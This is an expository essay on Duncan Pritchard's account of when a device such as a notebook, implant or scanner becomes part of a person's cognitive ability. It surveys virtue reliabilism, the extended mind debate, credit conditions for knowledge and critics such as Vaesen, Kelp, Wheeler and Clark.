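# Duncan Pritchard on when technology becomes part of a person's cognitive abilities

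## The question and the Edinburgh project that pursued it

Duncan Pritchard is a philosopher who works in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. He joined the University of Edinburgh in 2007 and later moved to the University of California, Irvine. Since 2010 he has argued that technology can become part of the cognitive ability by which a person knows something. In his view, the device must first be integrated into the person's cognitive character, the web of stable and reliable ways of forming beliefs that the person already has, such as eyesight, memory and trained skills. Until then, it is only a tool that the person uses.

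The question behind this view comes up whenever somebody gets a true answer with help. A biologist looks through a microscope and sees that a cell is dividing. A man checks his phone and learns that his train leaves at ten past six. Both now believe something true, but a device did much of the work of getting it right. Is the success theirs, and if only part of it is, do they know? Most people would say that they do. But a microscope or a phone is, in an obvious sense, not one of the knower's own cognitive processes. As Palermos pointed out in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, the verdict that they know therefore threatens one of the main theories of knowledge, which traces knowledge to those processes.

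### Knowledge as the work of an ability

The theory, virtue reliabilism, grew out of a simpler one, process reliabilism, on which a person knows something if a reliable process (one that mostly yields true beliefs) produced their true belief. *Varieties of Externalism* (Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues, 2014), a survey that Pritchard co-wrote, objects that this allows any reliable process to produce knowledge. Suppose that a brain lesion reliably gives someone true beliefs. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, uses this well-known case to show that reliability is not enough, because the beliefs come from a malfunction and the person does not know. Or suppose that a benevolent demon keeps rearranging the world to match whatever somebody believes. The beliefs are always true, but the believer deserves no credit for that.

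Virtue reliabilists repair the theory with the ability intuition, the idea that a true belief is knowledge only if the believer's cognitive ability produces it. Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began the modern movement, illustrates this with an expert archer who shoots well. A gust blows the arrow off course, and a guardian angel steers it back to the target. The shot is skilful, but it hits the target because of the angel's help. Sosa defines knowledge as belief that is true because it is competent.

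"Virtue" is a slightly misleading word here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* distinguishes virtue reliabilists, who count plain faculties such as perception and memory as virtues, from virtue responsibilists, who mean cultivated character traits such as open-mindedness. Pritchard reserves "intellectual virtue" for the cultivated traits and calls the rest abilities and faculties.

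John Greco, the other leading virtue reliabilist, supplied the notion of cognitive character. In his account, as Carter and colleagues report it, a process yields knowledge only if it belongs to the person's cognitive character, which requires it to be reliable, a settled disposition or habit, and not strange. The person needs no beliefs about how reliable the process is. It is enough that she relies on it when she is thinking conscientiously, meaning that she wants to believe what is true. Over time she stops using it in circumstances where it has failed. Greco thereby keeps some of the responsibility that people expect of a knower without requiring every knower to be able to defend her methods. Virtue reliabilists disagree about how much of the credit for a true belief must go to the person, and Pritchard's 2010 conditions depend on the answer.

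### Why epistemologists kept knowledge inside the body

None of this settles where an ability has to be located. A reliable, habitual, well-integrated way of forming beliefs might in principle include a device. Most epistemologists nevertheless assumed that it could not. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) calls this assumption epistemic individualism, the view that knowledge comes only from processes internal to the biological person. His main evidence is a 1986 remark by Alvin Goldman, the best-known process reliabilist, that "The sorts of processes we're discussing are purely internal processes." Goldman was excluding anything outside the thinker's "psychology". That word might be thought to allow for processes that extend beyond the biological person, but Pritchard adds that Goldman rejected this reading in conversation. Pritchard also quotes Sosa's definition of a competence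 as a disposition "with its basis resident in the competent agent".

Sosa's wording is weaker evidence than Goldman's, because a basis "resident in the agent" excludes devices only if the agent ends at the skin, which is the point in dispute. Still, Pritchard is surely right that neither author offers an argument here. He thinks Goldman simply assumes that cognition never extends beyond the body.

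Pritchard does think epistemic internalism offers a respectable route to individualism. Internalists hold that a person who knows something must have good reasons for it that she can bring to mind by reflection. Take someone who looks things up on a phone so fluently that it works for her like a second memory. An internalist will still want her to have a reason to trust the phone, such as its record of being right. Once she has one, her belief is supported by a reason in her own mind, and she is again using the phone as an instrument. Goldman and Sosa lack this motive for individualism because both are externalists, who allow knowledge without reasons of this kind. An externalist who wants to keep knowledge inside the body needs some other argument. The obvious one would be that cognition itself stays inside the body, which is a matter for the philosophy of mind rather than epistemology.

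### Otto's notebook

There, Clark and Chalmers (1998) had already argued the opposite in *The Extended Mind*. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to find the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had shown that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not only to put it in place, so they are using the screen to do some of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a third case, in which a player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They thought nobody would deny that the implant's work was cognitive, and they saw no reason to treat the button differently.

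Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would unhesitatingly count as part of their thinking were it done inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because its entries guide his actions just as stored memories guide hers. They list four features that support this: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook,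 he can easily get at the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, and they doubted that the Internet would often qualify.

The paper contains two claims. Extended cognition is the claim that cognitive *processes* can include things outside the body. The extended mind thesis adds that *states* such as beliefs can too. Pritchard needs only extended cognition. Clark and Chalmers did not ask whether Otto *knows* where the museum is, although they wrote that actions like the Tetris player's call for a "spread of epistemic credit".

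Critics reply that notebooks and buttons assist cognition without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of the thinking because it is coupled to the thinker, which is no better than counting the nerves that drive a muscle as part of the muscle. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends a more conservative hypothesis, that thinking depends heavily on external aids but does not include them. He argues that this hypothesis can explain the same findings and is therefore preferable.

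Philosophers have not settled this dispute; Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, was still answering Adams and Aizawa nearly two decades after the original paper. Pritchard stays out of it, and in his later work he takes extended cognition as given and asks what follows for knowledge. In 2018 he assumed that extended cognition is real and fairly common. By 2022 he doubted whether even Otto qualifies, because leafing through a notebook lacks the fluency of remembering, and a standard loose enough to include Otto might include far too many uses of technology. These positions are only just compatible. If Otto, the textbook case, may not qualify, the claim that extended cognition is common has to rest on other cases, such as practised phone users, and nobody can grant it for them without looking at how they use their phones.

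Some of Pritchard's account does not depend on the assumption, however. He distinguishes extended knowledge, which comes from an extended cognitive process, from knowledge that technology merely facilitates. Astronomers learning to map deep space with the Hubble telescope have the facilitated kind, because their own expertise explains a significant part of their success and the telescope supports it from outside. If Rupert turned out to be right, these astronomers would still know just as much, but Pritchard would have to give up the claim that a telescope or a phone could ever be part of somebody's ability.

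### The Extended Knowledge Project

In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Pritchard traced his interest in the subject to his arrival at Edinburgh, where philosophers work in the same school as psychologists and linguists and where Andy Clark was then teaching. He had wanted an epistemology that took account of cognitive science, and his own discipline seemed to him "strikingly individualistic" next to Clark's work. This led him to write *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis* (Pritchard 2010), which he believes to be the first paper on the epistemology of extended cognition. In it he argued that virtue epistemology and extended cognition are compatible, provided that virtue epistemology is construed in the right way. He described that construal as anti-individualist only later.

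The 2010 paper led to the Extended Knowledge Project. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, supported the project from 2013 to 2015 with a grant that the University of Edinburgh records as £505,482. Pritchard was principal investigator, Clark and Jesper Kallestrup were co-investigators, and J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos held the postdoctoral fellowships. Pritchard chose the team to cover both sides of the subject. Carter came from epistemology and Palermos from cognitive science, while Kallestrup had published in both epistemology and the philosophy of mind and could connect Pritchard's work with Clark's. According to the Extended Knowledge Project's *The Project*, an international network of about fifty researchers grew around them.

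The project aimed to explore systematically the ways in which knowledge might be "external" to the knower. The team divided the work into three phases. They first mapped the existing positions and how they fit together. They then studied technological extension, asking among other things how much responsibility a person bears for a belief that a device helped to form, and whether extended knowledge has the special value that philosophers often attribute to knowledge. In the last phase they studied social extension, in which other people take the place of the device. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that a spouse with a good memory might serve someone as the notebook serves Otto.

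Social extension, unlike extension through devices, raises the question of whose knowledge results. The project's own description did not distinguish social extension from distributed cognition, in which a group thinks as a unit, but Pritchard later did. One scientist's thinking may extend through her colleagues and yield knowledge that is hers alone. For a research team to know something that no member knows, the team itself must be the thinker, and Pritchard puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that this has happened.

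The Extended Knowledge Project also planned practical work with teachers, on whether the devices pupils use are tools or parts of a larger cognitive whole, and with computer scientists, on the design of search engines and online encyclopaedias. Its news page lists a piece by Palermos and Pritchard on whether pupils should use Google in exams, and a paper in which Carter and Palermos asked whether hacking someone's computer could amount to a personal assault. The second question arises because, if a device is part of a person's mind, damage to it begins to look like damage to the person.

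The project led to special issues of journals, two international conferences and many articles. Oxford University Press published two collections in 2018, *Extended Epistemology* and *Socially Extended Epistemology*, and the bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists all five team members as editors of both. The mapping phase produced *Varieties of Externalism*, which is still the best guide to how the different forms of externalism fit together and where they do not.

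Much of that paper separates two debates that both use the term "externalism". Externalists in epistemology deny that a knower must always have reflective access to what justifies her belief. Externalists in the philosophy of mind deny that the mind is entirely in the head. To test whether accepting extended cognition commits anyone to externalism about justification, Carter and colleagues give Otto a counterpart who also has Alzheimer's disease but does not usually bother with notebooks. Just once, the counterpart buys one and writes down the museum's address. Five minutes later neither man has the address in his head, but both know that they can look it up. If extended cognition is true, Otto has some justification that his counterpart lacks, because only Otto's notebook is part of his cognitive processes. Yet the two men seem to have the same things available to them on reflection, which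 is a problem for an internalist about justification. An internalist who accepts extended cognition can reply that Otto's reflection extends into his notebook too. Carter and colleagues leave the question open.

They think luck poses a harder problem. Many epistemologists, including Pritchard, require knowledge to be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have gone wrong while forming the belief in the same way. Suppose a prankster steals Otto's notebook and shifts every appointment by an hour except the doctor's at noon. Otto reads "noon" and believes it. He seems merely lucky to be right. But if the notebook is part of his way of forming the belief, then forming it in the same way involves a notebook with the correct entry, so his belief counts as safe. Treating a device as part of the thinker can therefore let a belief meet the safety requirement despite the kind of luck the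 requirement was meant to rule out. The case is especially awkward for Pritchard because he thinks knowledge requires both safety and ability.

The authors thought virtue reliabilism fit more naturally with extended cognition. They compared Greco's requirements for belonging to a cognitive character with Clark's conditions for counting an outside resource as part of the mind, and judged them to be very similar, if not the same. They are less alike than that, because Greco requires a process to deliver mostly truths, while Clark requires the person to accept what the resource delivers more or less automatically, which a credulous person could do with a notebook full of errors. The authors' second argument does not depend on this similarity. Greco also describes integration as cooperative interaction among the parts of a cognitive system, and cognitive scientists who defend extended cognition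 use much the same test to decide whether a person and a device form one system. On this reading, whether a device is integrated depends on how it interacts with the rest of the person's thinking.

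## The 2010 conditions for counting a device as part of an ability

In his 2010 paper *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, Pritchard first asks what separates a cognitive ability from any other process that reliably gives a person true beliefs. He then asks whether a notebook or an implant could be part of such an ability.

### Reliable processes that are not abilities

Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading drifts at random within a certain range. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper brings the room to the temperature displayed. Temp's beliefs are always true, yet he does not know how warm the room is. As with the benevolent demon, the facts change to fit the beliefs, so Temp would be right even if the thermometer were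 only painted on the wall.

Pritchard uses Alvin, a version of the brain-lesion case, to argue that a reliable process can fail to give a person knowledge even when it takes place entirely in their head. Alvin's lesion makes him arrive at correct answers to sums, but like Temp, he does not know the answers. According to Pritchard, this is because the process is not integrated into Alvin's cognitive character. Temp's failure therefore cannot be explained just by the fact that the source of his reliability lies outside him.

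Alvin's case shows only that a location under the skin is not enough to make a process an ability. Such a location could still be necessary. Pritchard's point is better read as a challenge to anyone who wants to require it. If integration explains why the lesion doesn't count as an ability, and integration has nothing to do with location, they need a separate reason for the requirement.

### How much of the credit must go to the knower

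Pritchard considers two ways of building integration into a theory of knowledge:

- On the weak credit condition, a person knows something *only if* her true belief comes from a reliable process that is integrated into her cognitive character, in such a way that her success is creditable *to a significant degree* to her cognitive agency.
- On the strong credit condition, a person knows something *if and only if* her true belief comes from a reliable, integrated process of this kind and her success is creditable *primarily* to her cognitive agency.

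The strong and weak conditions differ in how much credit they demand and in what they are for. The strong condition is a full definition of knowledge, so anyone who meets it knows. The weak condition is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, so Pritchard needs a further requirement, safety, to deal with luck.

The strong condition is the more ambitious theory, and it is attractive because it promises to do without the further requirement. Roderick Chisholm imagined someone who sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a rock. Her eyesight is part of why she has this true belief, but the belief is true mainly because of the hidden sheep. The strong condition therefore implies that she does not know there is a sheep in the field. Kelp (2013), in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, adds that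 the theory would explain why knowledge is worth having, since success through ability is generally worth more than success by luck.

Pritchard argues that the strong condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge. Barney is driving through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. He has good eyesight and correctly believes that it is a barn. His success is primarily creditable to his ability, but he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake. Jenny steps off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The stranger, who knows the area, directs her correctly. Most people would say that Jenny now knows the way, although most of the credit for her being right belongs to the stranger.

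How much ability a person needs in order to know something therefore depends on her environment. Jenny is in a friendly environment, where passers-by mostly give honest and accurate directions, so she needs to contribute only a little. Presumably, she would not have asked a toddler or believed an absurd answer. Barney is in an unfriendly environment, where even excellent eyesight does not give him knowledge. The weak condition is consistent with both verdicts, because Jenny and Barney both meet it and Pritchard attributes Barney's lack of knowledge to a lack of safety.

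Not everyone accepts the verdict on Jenny. Her case derives from one by Jennifer Lackey, in which a traveller named Morris asks a stranger in Chicago the way to the Sears Tower. Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, reports that Wayne Riggs, a defender of the credit view, denied that Morris knows, calling his way of forming the belief "terrible epistemic practice". If Morris chose his informant more carefully, he would deserve more of the credit, and the counterexample would be weaker. Vaesen was inclined to think that Morris knows, but he wanted a case that did not depend on that judgment, and technology seemed to provide one.

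### What a person must do to make a device her own

Before looking for counterexamples among devices, Pritchard has to say when a device is integrated at all. Otto, the man with the notebook, meets the standard easily. He knows that his notebook is reliable and why, because he wrote the entries carefully himself, so his use of it counts as reflective integration. Suppose instead that Otto carried a device that gave him correct information, and that he accepted all of it without ever asking whether the device was reliable. He would be right just as often, but his position would be much closer to Alvin's.

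Not every ability requires such reflection. Small children know a great deal by looking, and few adults could explain what makes their eyesight reliable. Pritchard illustrates the difference with two cases. Tempo has had a device in his body since birth that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature around him, and he has no more need to investigate it than other people have to investigate their eyes. Tempo\* receives the same device as an adult, while he is in a coma, and nobody tells him. When he wakes up, he finds that he has beliefs about the temperature and accepts them. Pritchard denies that Tempo\* knows what the temperature is.

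The devices are the same, so the difference must lie in the two men's histories. Tempo's cognitive character developed around his device, which was never an addition to an earlier way of thinking, whereas Tempo\* already had settled faculties and some sense of what they could do. When a wholly new kind of belief starts to appear, a responsible thinker wonders where it comes from. If he does not, the credit for the beliefs being true belongs to whoever installed the device. *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* therefore finds two requirements in Pritchard's notion of credit, that the belief be attributable to the person's ability and that the person take responsibility for it.

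| Case | Source of the true belief | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|
| Temp | Broken thermometer, with a helper who adjusts the room | No: not his ability |
| Alvin | Brain lesion | No: not integrated |
| Barney | Good eyesight among fake barns | No: ability, but too much luck |
| Jenny | A well-informed stranger | Yes: significant credit is enough |
| Otto | Notebook that he knows to be reliable, and why | Yes: reflective integration |
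| Otto with an unquestioned device | Device he has never assessed | No: not integrated |
| Tempo | Device present from birth | Yes: no reflection needed |
| Tempo\*, on waking | The same device, newly installed | No: not integrated |
| Tempo\*, ten years on | The same device, long in use | Yes, if he has found out that it is reliable and why |

The last row is the hardest case for the account. If Tempo\* has spent ten years comparing his hunches with thermometers and has learnt about the implant, he clearly meets the 2010 standard. But suppose he has merely lived with the implant, dressing according to his hunches, noticing when they conflict with the frost on the window, and otherwise giving them no thought. By now the device works in him much as Tempo's does. To keep denying that he has knowledge, Pritchard would have to say that how an ability began still matters long afterwards, and it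 is hard to see why it should.

It is also unclear how much a person has to know about what makes a process reliable. Otto needs only to remember that he wrote things down carefully. Someone who recovers her hearing through a cochlear implant may soon know that it works but have only a vague idea how. It would be harsh to say that she cannot yet use it to know that the telephone is ringing, so it should be enough for her to say that her surgeon fitted it and that it has been right so far.

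Pritchard's later work raises a deeper difficulty. In 2018 he held that a person who trusts her phone because she has a reason to trust it is using it as an instrument. Otto, as described in 2010, has such a reason to trust his notebook. By the later argument, then, the reflection that was supposed to make the notebook part of his ability would keep it a tool.

### Sissi and the baggage scanner

Pritchard also used the Otto example to argue against the strong condition. In the original story, Otto devised the notebook system, so most of the credit for its results can go to him. Pritchard then imagines that Otto's wife sets up the system, teaches him to use it and plays a crucial part in keeping it working, and finds it "hard to judge" whether Otto's successes are still primarily his own. The weak condition does not require an answer, because Otto still deserves significant credit and so can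 know when his appointments are.

Vaesen went further and argued that such cases refute the strong condition. He targeted Greco's version, which requires the knower's cognitive faculties to be the most salient part of the causal explanation of why she believes the truth. He first considered an ordinary working thermometer, whose manufacturer seems to deserve some credit, but he saw two weaknesses in the example. The user chooses to consult the thermometer, so she remains in control. Also, without the thermometer she would have no belief about the temperature, whereas Vaesen needed a case in which she would otherwise have had a false one.

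Vaesen uses an example from airport security. People who watch X-ray images of luggage soon stop paying attention, and their performance falls by almost 50 per cent after half an hour. Newer scanners counter this by occasionally adding a false image of a forbidden object. When the inspector clicks on it, a message tells her that it was a test. Sissi has worked with the old scanners all her life. Her supervisor Joseph, who helped design the new one, explains to her how it works. The false images keep her alert, and one day she spots a real bomb. With the old scanner, she would have missed it and believed that the bag was safe. Vaesen argues that her faculties are the same in either case, so the machine explains why she gets it right. He concludes that Sissi knows there is a bomb, but that most of the credit is not hers.

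Vaesen argues that allowing credit to be shared would make Chisholm's sheep case count as knowledge again, since the woman's eyesight also deserves part of the credit. He would keep only a necessary condition, that the knower's reliable faculties are an *important* part of the explanation. This is very nearly Pritchard's weak condition, and Vaesen remarks that it will disappoint anyone who hoped for a definition of knowledge. He says his argument for it is new, because Pritchard first rejected the strong condition on the basis of testimony and then showed that the weak one suits extended cognition, whereas his own argument does not rely on testimony.

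Kelp replied that neither man's argument depends on extended cognition. In his examples, Otto keeps his memory because a doctor regularly gives him a new drug, and Sissi stays alert because of a pill Joseph has invented. Neither case involves a device, but both raise the same doubts about credit. If we focus on the doctor or the pill, the credit seems to belong to them. If we take them for granted and ask how well Otto or Sissi did, it returns to Otto or Sissi. The most salient cause changes with the conversation, but whether somebody knows something does not seem to. Defenders of the strong condition had already faced other forms of this problem.

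The drug cases are convincing. Vaesen supports his verdict by asking why airports with the new scanners find more forbidden objects, and the answer is obviously the scanners. It does not follow that the scanners also best explain why Sissi noticed this bomb. But Kelp's point does not by itself defend the strong condition, because showing that a problem is familiar does not solve it. Kelp offers two solutions. Greco can say that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, as Edward Craig proposed, and that we then care how well a person's faculties work, not who keeps them working. The drawback is that "Sissi knows there is a bomb" comes out false in a conversation about the merits of scanners. Sosa can drop salience and ask whether Sissi's success manifests a competence.

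According to Kelp, Vaesen replied with a dilemma about the claim that a knower's success is "due to" her ability. On a strong reading, the woman who saw the dog may not count as knowing, but neither does Sissi, while on a weak reading they both do. Kelp (2014) answered in a second paper, also entitled *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, by distinguishing the things a competence involves. An archer's competence has a basis in the archer, but it also requires her to be in good shape (awake and sober, for instance) and the situation to be right, with enough light and no strong wind. Suitable equipment is part of the situation. A very heavy bow might exhaust even a strong archer after fifteen minutes, while a light one lets a weaker archer shoot well for hours. The new scanner helps Sissi as a light bow helps an archer, by keeping her alert for longer, and everything her competence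 requires is in place when she sees the bomb. The situation is wrong for the woman in front of the dog, so her true belief does not manifest her competence.

This is a good answer to Vaesen, though it leaves the new scanner as the most salient cause of Sissi's success, which Kelp accepts. It does not defend the strong condition against the Barney case. Kelp says that fake barns need separate treatment, which he and Sosa have attempted elsewhere. It also does not support the view that devices can become parts of abilities, because on Kelp's analysis the scanner is no more part of Sissi's competence than daylight is part of the archer's.

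### Credit and ownership

Perhaps the scanner was never part of Sissi's cognitive system. Vaesen deliberately relied on an "ultralight" version of extended cognition, which claims only that cognition depends heavily on outside aids, something Rupert's conservative hypothesis also allows. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, objects that this is merely *embedded* cognition, not extended cognition proper. If the scanner were part of Sissi's cognitive system, "extended Sissi" would have an ability that she lacked before and would deserve credit for using it. Vaesen had seen this possibility and left it to others to defend.

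The distinction also matters outside airports. Wheeler discusses experiments in which Betsy Sparrow and colleagues had people type forty trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would delete the statements remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. Suppose someone remembers only where such a file is stored. Wheeler says that, before opening it, she knows the facts in it if the computer is part of her memory, but knows only where to find them if the computer merely supports her memory.

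The 2010 account then depends on when a device is part of the system, and this is its weakest point. In an endnote, Pritchard uses our judgement about credit to decide whether a process is integrated. But integration was supposed to explain why Otto deserves the credit and Alvin doesn't. If we work out that the notebook is integrated from the fact that Otto deserves credit, then saying he deserves it because the notebook is integrated explains nothing further.

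Our judgements about credit are also a poor guide in the disputed cases. Kenneth Aizawa, a leading critic of extended cognition, imagined a student called Otis who skips his organic chemistry classes, smuggles note cards into the exam and earns an A. When his tutor finds out, Otis pleads that the cards were part of his extended memory. The tutor fails him because he did not use the capacities that the exam was testing. Wheeler thinks Otis might win on appeal if he had used the cards for so long that they had become part of his ordinary thinking. Whether the tutor or Wheeler would give Otis credit depends on whether they see the cards as a crib or as part of his memory, so neither could use a judgement about credit to persuade the other.

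Reflective integration gives Pritchard a better test than the endnote does. We can establish whether a person knows that a process is reliable, and why, without first deciding how much credit he deserves. Reflective integration can therefore explain credit when a device is acquired in adulthood. It cannot explain credit in Tempo's case or for ordinary eyesight, since neither requires such knowledge, and the 2010 paper offers no equally definite test for them.

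Wheeler tries to supply the missing explanation using the story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman whom Seneca ridiculed. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he would forget the name of Achilles, so he bought slaves, had them learn the poets by heart and stationed them at the end of his couch at dinner. He believed that he knew whatever any of them knew. According to Wheeler, Sabinus was right that a thinker gets credit for the work of the cognitive resources he owns, but wrong to think that legal ownership was the relevant kind. On this view, a thinker owns a resource in the relevant sense because it is functionally integrated with the rest of his thinking, and this ownership gives him the credit that knowledge requires.

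This puts the explanation in the right order, but Wheeler asks for integration "of the right sort" without specifying the sort. Rupert had proposed a formal measure of how closely the parts of a system depend on one another, which would at least be independent of credit. But according to Rupert, every part of the cognitive system is in the body. Wheeler thinks that Rupert gives too much weight to permanence and that a device can be part of a system temporarily.

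A purely functional standard would also conflict with some of Pritchard's verdicts. Alvin presumably uses the answers his lesion produces to check his change and plan his budget, and if one looked wrong he might work it out again on paper. Tempo\* can put on a coat because of his implant on the day he leaves hospital. If connections like these are enough, the new processes count as part of both men's cognitive abilities almost at once, and Pritchard loses his reason for denying them knowledge. Anyone who wants to keep the verdicts must say what else the right sort of integration involves.

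### Epistemic dependence

Pritchard, partly with Jesper Kallestrup, later developed what the cases of Barney and Jenny have in common into the thesis of epistemic dependence, that whether a person knows can depend to a significant degree on factors outside her cognitive agency. Pritchard (2015), *Epistemic dependence*, is about this thesis. The dependence can be positive, as when helpful surroundings let Jenny know even though she contributes little herself, or negative, as when Barney's surroundings deprive him of knowledge despite his good eyesight. Pritchard and Kallestrup's most extreme negative case concerns two people who are exactly alike, with the same past and the same things in front of them. One of them lacks knowledge that her twin has, because she could easily have encountered something misleading, though she never did.

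Kallestrup and Pritchard take this to be incompatible with the strong condition, since the twins are equally able and equally successful. Broncano-Berrocal disagrees and has offered an account of ability meant to accommodate dependence while keeping the idea that knowledge is success because of ability. The weak condition also has a problem, because the phrase "to a significant degree" does not specify which outside influences are compatible with knowledge. *Degrees of Epistemic Dependence* (2021) points out that this must be specified once knowledge requires less from the knower.

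In 2010 Pritchard thought that epistemic dependence was very important for understanding how extended knowledge is possible. By 2018 he held that dependence gives us a reason to reject epistemic individualism whether or not cognition ever extends beyond the body, and that it also makes extended knowledge easier to defend.

The separation is an improvement, because nothing in Jenny's case suggests that the stranger is part of her mind. But an individualist could accept everything Pritchard says about Jenny and Barney and still insist that only their own hearing, eyesight and judgement give them knowledge, and that these work well in some places and badly in others. Dependence refutes the view that a person's internal processes alone settle whether she knows something, but it doesn't show that a phone or an implant can be one of the processes *by which* she knows. Pritchard still needs an account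 of integration to show that.

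## Integration without reflection, and whether AI systems can meet it

People can know things by looking without first confirming that their eyesight is reliable, and Pritchard built his 2018 account of integration on cases like this. Suppose a woman is searching for her keys. She sees her coat on a chair, remembers that she wore it yesterday, and looks at its pockets. What she sees prompts her memory, which in turn guides where she looks next. If she remembers leaving the keys on the hook but sees that the hook is empty, she responds to the conflict, perhaps by deciding that she misremembered, looking again, or leaving the question open until she knows more. She does all this without thinking about her eyesight itself.

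On the 2018 account, a reliable process that includes a device belongs to a person's cognitive character if it works with her other faculties. This means that its outputs feed other processes, which in turn affect how she uses it, that conflicts lead to adjustments, and that she uses the device as fluently as her own memory. She needs no independent reason to trust it. This unreflective integration gives Pritchard a test that the 2010 paper lacked, one that applies to ordinary eyesight and to Tempo's inborn device without starting from a judgement about credit.

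However, the idea was already present in 2010. Clark (2015) points out in *What 'Extended Me' Knows* that Pritchard counted a new and unexamined capacity as weakly integrated if the person would respond to discrepancies between it and her other faculties. Pritchard also allowed that, given time, someone who never learns of his implant can count as having integrated it. So Tempo\* has an easier way to gain knowledge than finding out what makes his implant reliable. Neither paper specifies how much time or interaction is enough.

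### The loop between a person and a telescope

Greco imagined a student who picks an algorithm on a whim and uses it to solve a maths problem correctly. Her correct answer is not knowledge, because she could just as well have picked a wrong algorithm. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* (2014), uses the case to show how habit helps. If she had used the algorithm regularly, she could have found out where it fails and then trusted it elsewhere without a view about why it works. He concludes that a person who wants to believe the truth may rely on an integrated process simply because she has no doubts about it. Integration itself, on his account, requires only the cooperative interaction that Greco described.

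Palermos uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, to extend this to devices. Someone who glances at a wall thermometer is affected by it but does not affect it. Someone focusing a telescope turns the knob, sees the image sharpen, goes too far and turns back. At each moment her movements depend on the image and the image depends on her movements. If x is the state of the person and y the state of the telescope, the two change together:

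dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y)

For the thermometer, y does not depend on x, so we can work out what the thermometer does first and then treat that as an input to the person. For the telescope, we have to solve both equations at once.

Palermos treats such a pair as one system because the loop produces properties that belong only to the whole, and because it prevents us from dividing the process into separate inputs and outputs. He adds that an expert with a faulty instrument would fail no matter how skilled she was, so the instrument must be part of the ability that explains her success.

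These arguments establish less than he wants. Two tennis players in a rally are also in a continuous mutual loop, and the rally belongs to neither alone, but one player's forehand does not become part of the other's ability. The loop shows that there is a single system, but not whose ability it is. As for the faulty instrument, a person with perfect eyesight cannot see in the dark, but that does not make daylight part of her eyesight.

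Pritchard is more cautious about scientific instruments. In the *Symposium on Pritchard's Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, with Farina and colleagues, he says a scientist's successful use of an instrument gives her extended knowledge, rather than just facilitated knowledge, only if the instrument is sufficiently integrated with her own faculties. A novice focusing a telescope would probably satisfy Palermos's condition but would not yet have the fluency Pritchard requires.

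### Does a reason to trust a device turn it back into a tool?

By the 2010 standard, Otto's reasons for trusting his notebook make it part of his cognitive ability, but by Pritchard's 2018 argument those same reasons make it only a tool. Perhaps the two papers describe different stages of Otto's use of the notebook. He may examine it when he adopts it and then consult it for years without reflecting on whether to trust it. Clark thinks a real Otto would probably go through a reflective stage, and that the notebook would stay outside his mind only if he never got past that stage.

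This removes much of the tension. A woman whose optician tells her that her eyesight is perfect has gained an excellent reason to trust her eyes, but they do not become instruments. Whether something is a tool depends on whether the person reaches her beliefs *by way of* such a reason, not merely on whether she has one. An engineer does this when she concludes that the pressure must be forty because the gauge reads forty and the gauge is accurate. Otto may have reasoned like this in his first week with the notebook and then stopped.

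But both papers need revision. If fluent use is what makes the notebook part of Otto's thinking, his original endorsement only made it responsible to rely on the notebook until habit took over. The 2018 claim also has to be limited to reasons a person is actively relying on. Pritchard may not welcome this, since he seems to need the broader claim for his argument that intellectual virtues cannot be extended.

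Clark turns the problem into a dilemma. If Otto consciously treats the notebook as something whose reliability he must look after, it looks like equipment. If he does not, by the 2010 standard it cannot give him knowledge. Clark says that he and Chalmers deliberately left such reflections out of the story because people do not treat their own memories that way. He also rejects the intuition that new equipment calls for a period of reflection. Fred Adams, a critic of extended cognition, had observed that people given replacement lenses in cataract surgery can trust what they see, perhaps at once, without knowing what makes the lenses reliable.

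Clark's solution is that the brain does the checking. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It weights each error by an estimate of how reliable the source is, and this estimate is known as *precision*. In fog, for example, the brain gives less weight to vision.

Clark applies this to a variant of Temp, the man whose hidden helper adjusts the room to match a broken thermometer. In the variant, the subject is Temp2, and her helper takes Wednesdays off. She sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer, and over time her brain learns to disregard the thermometer on that day without her noticing. If the helper took Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark thinks Otto's brain can assess the notebook's entries in the same automatic way, so Otto can know things through the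 notebook without consciously scrutinizing it.

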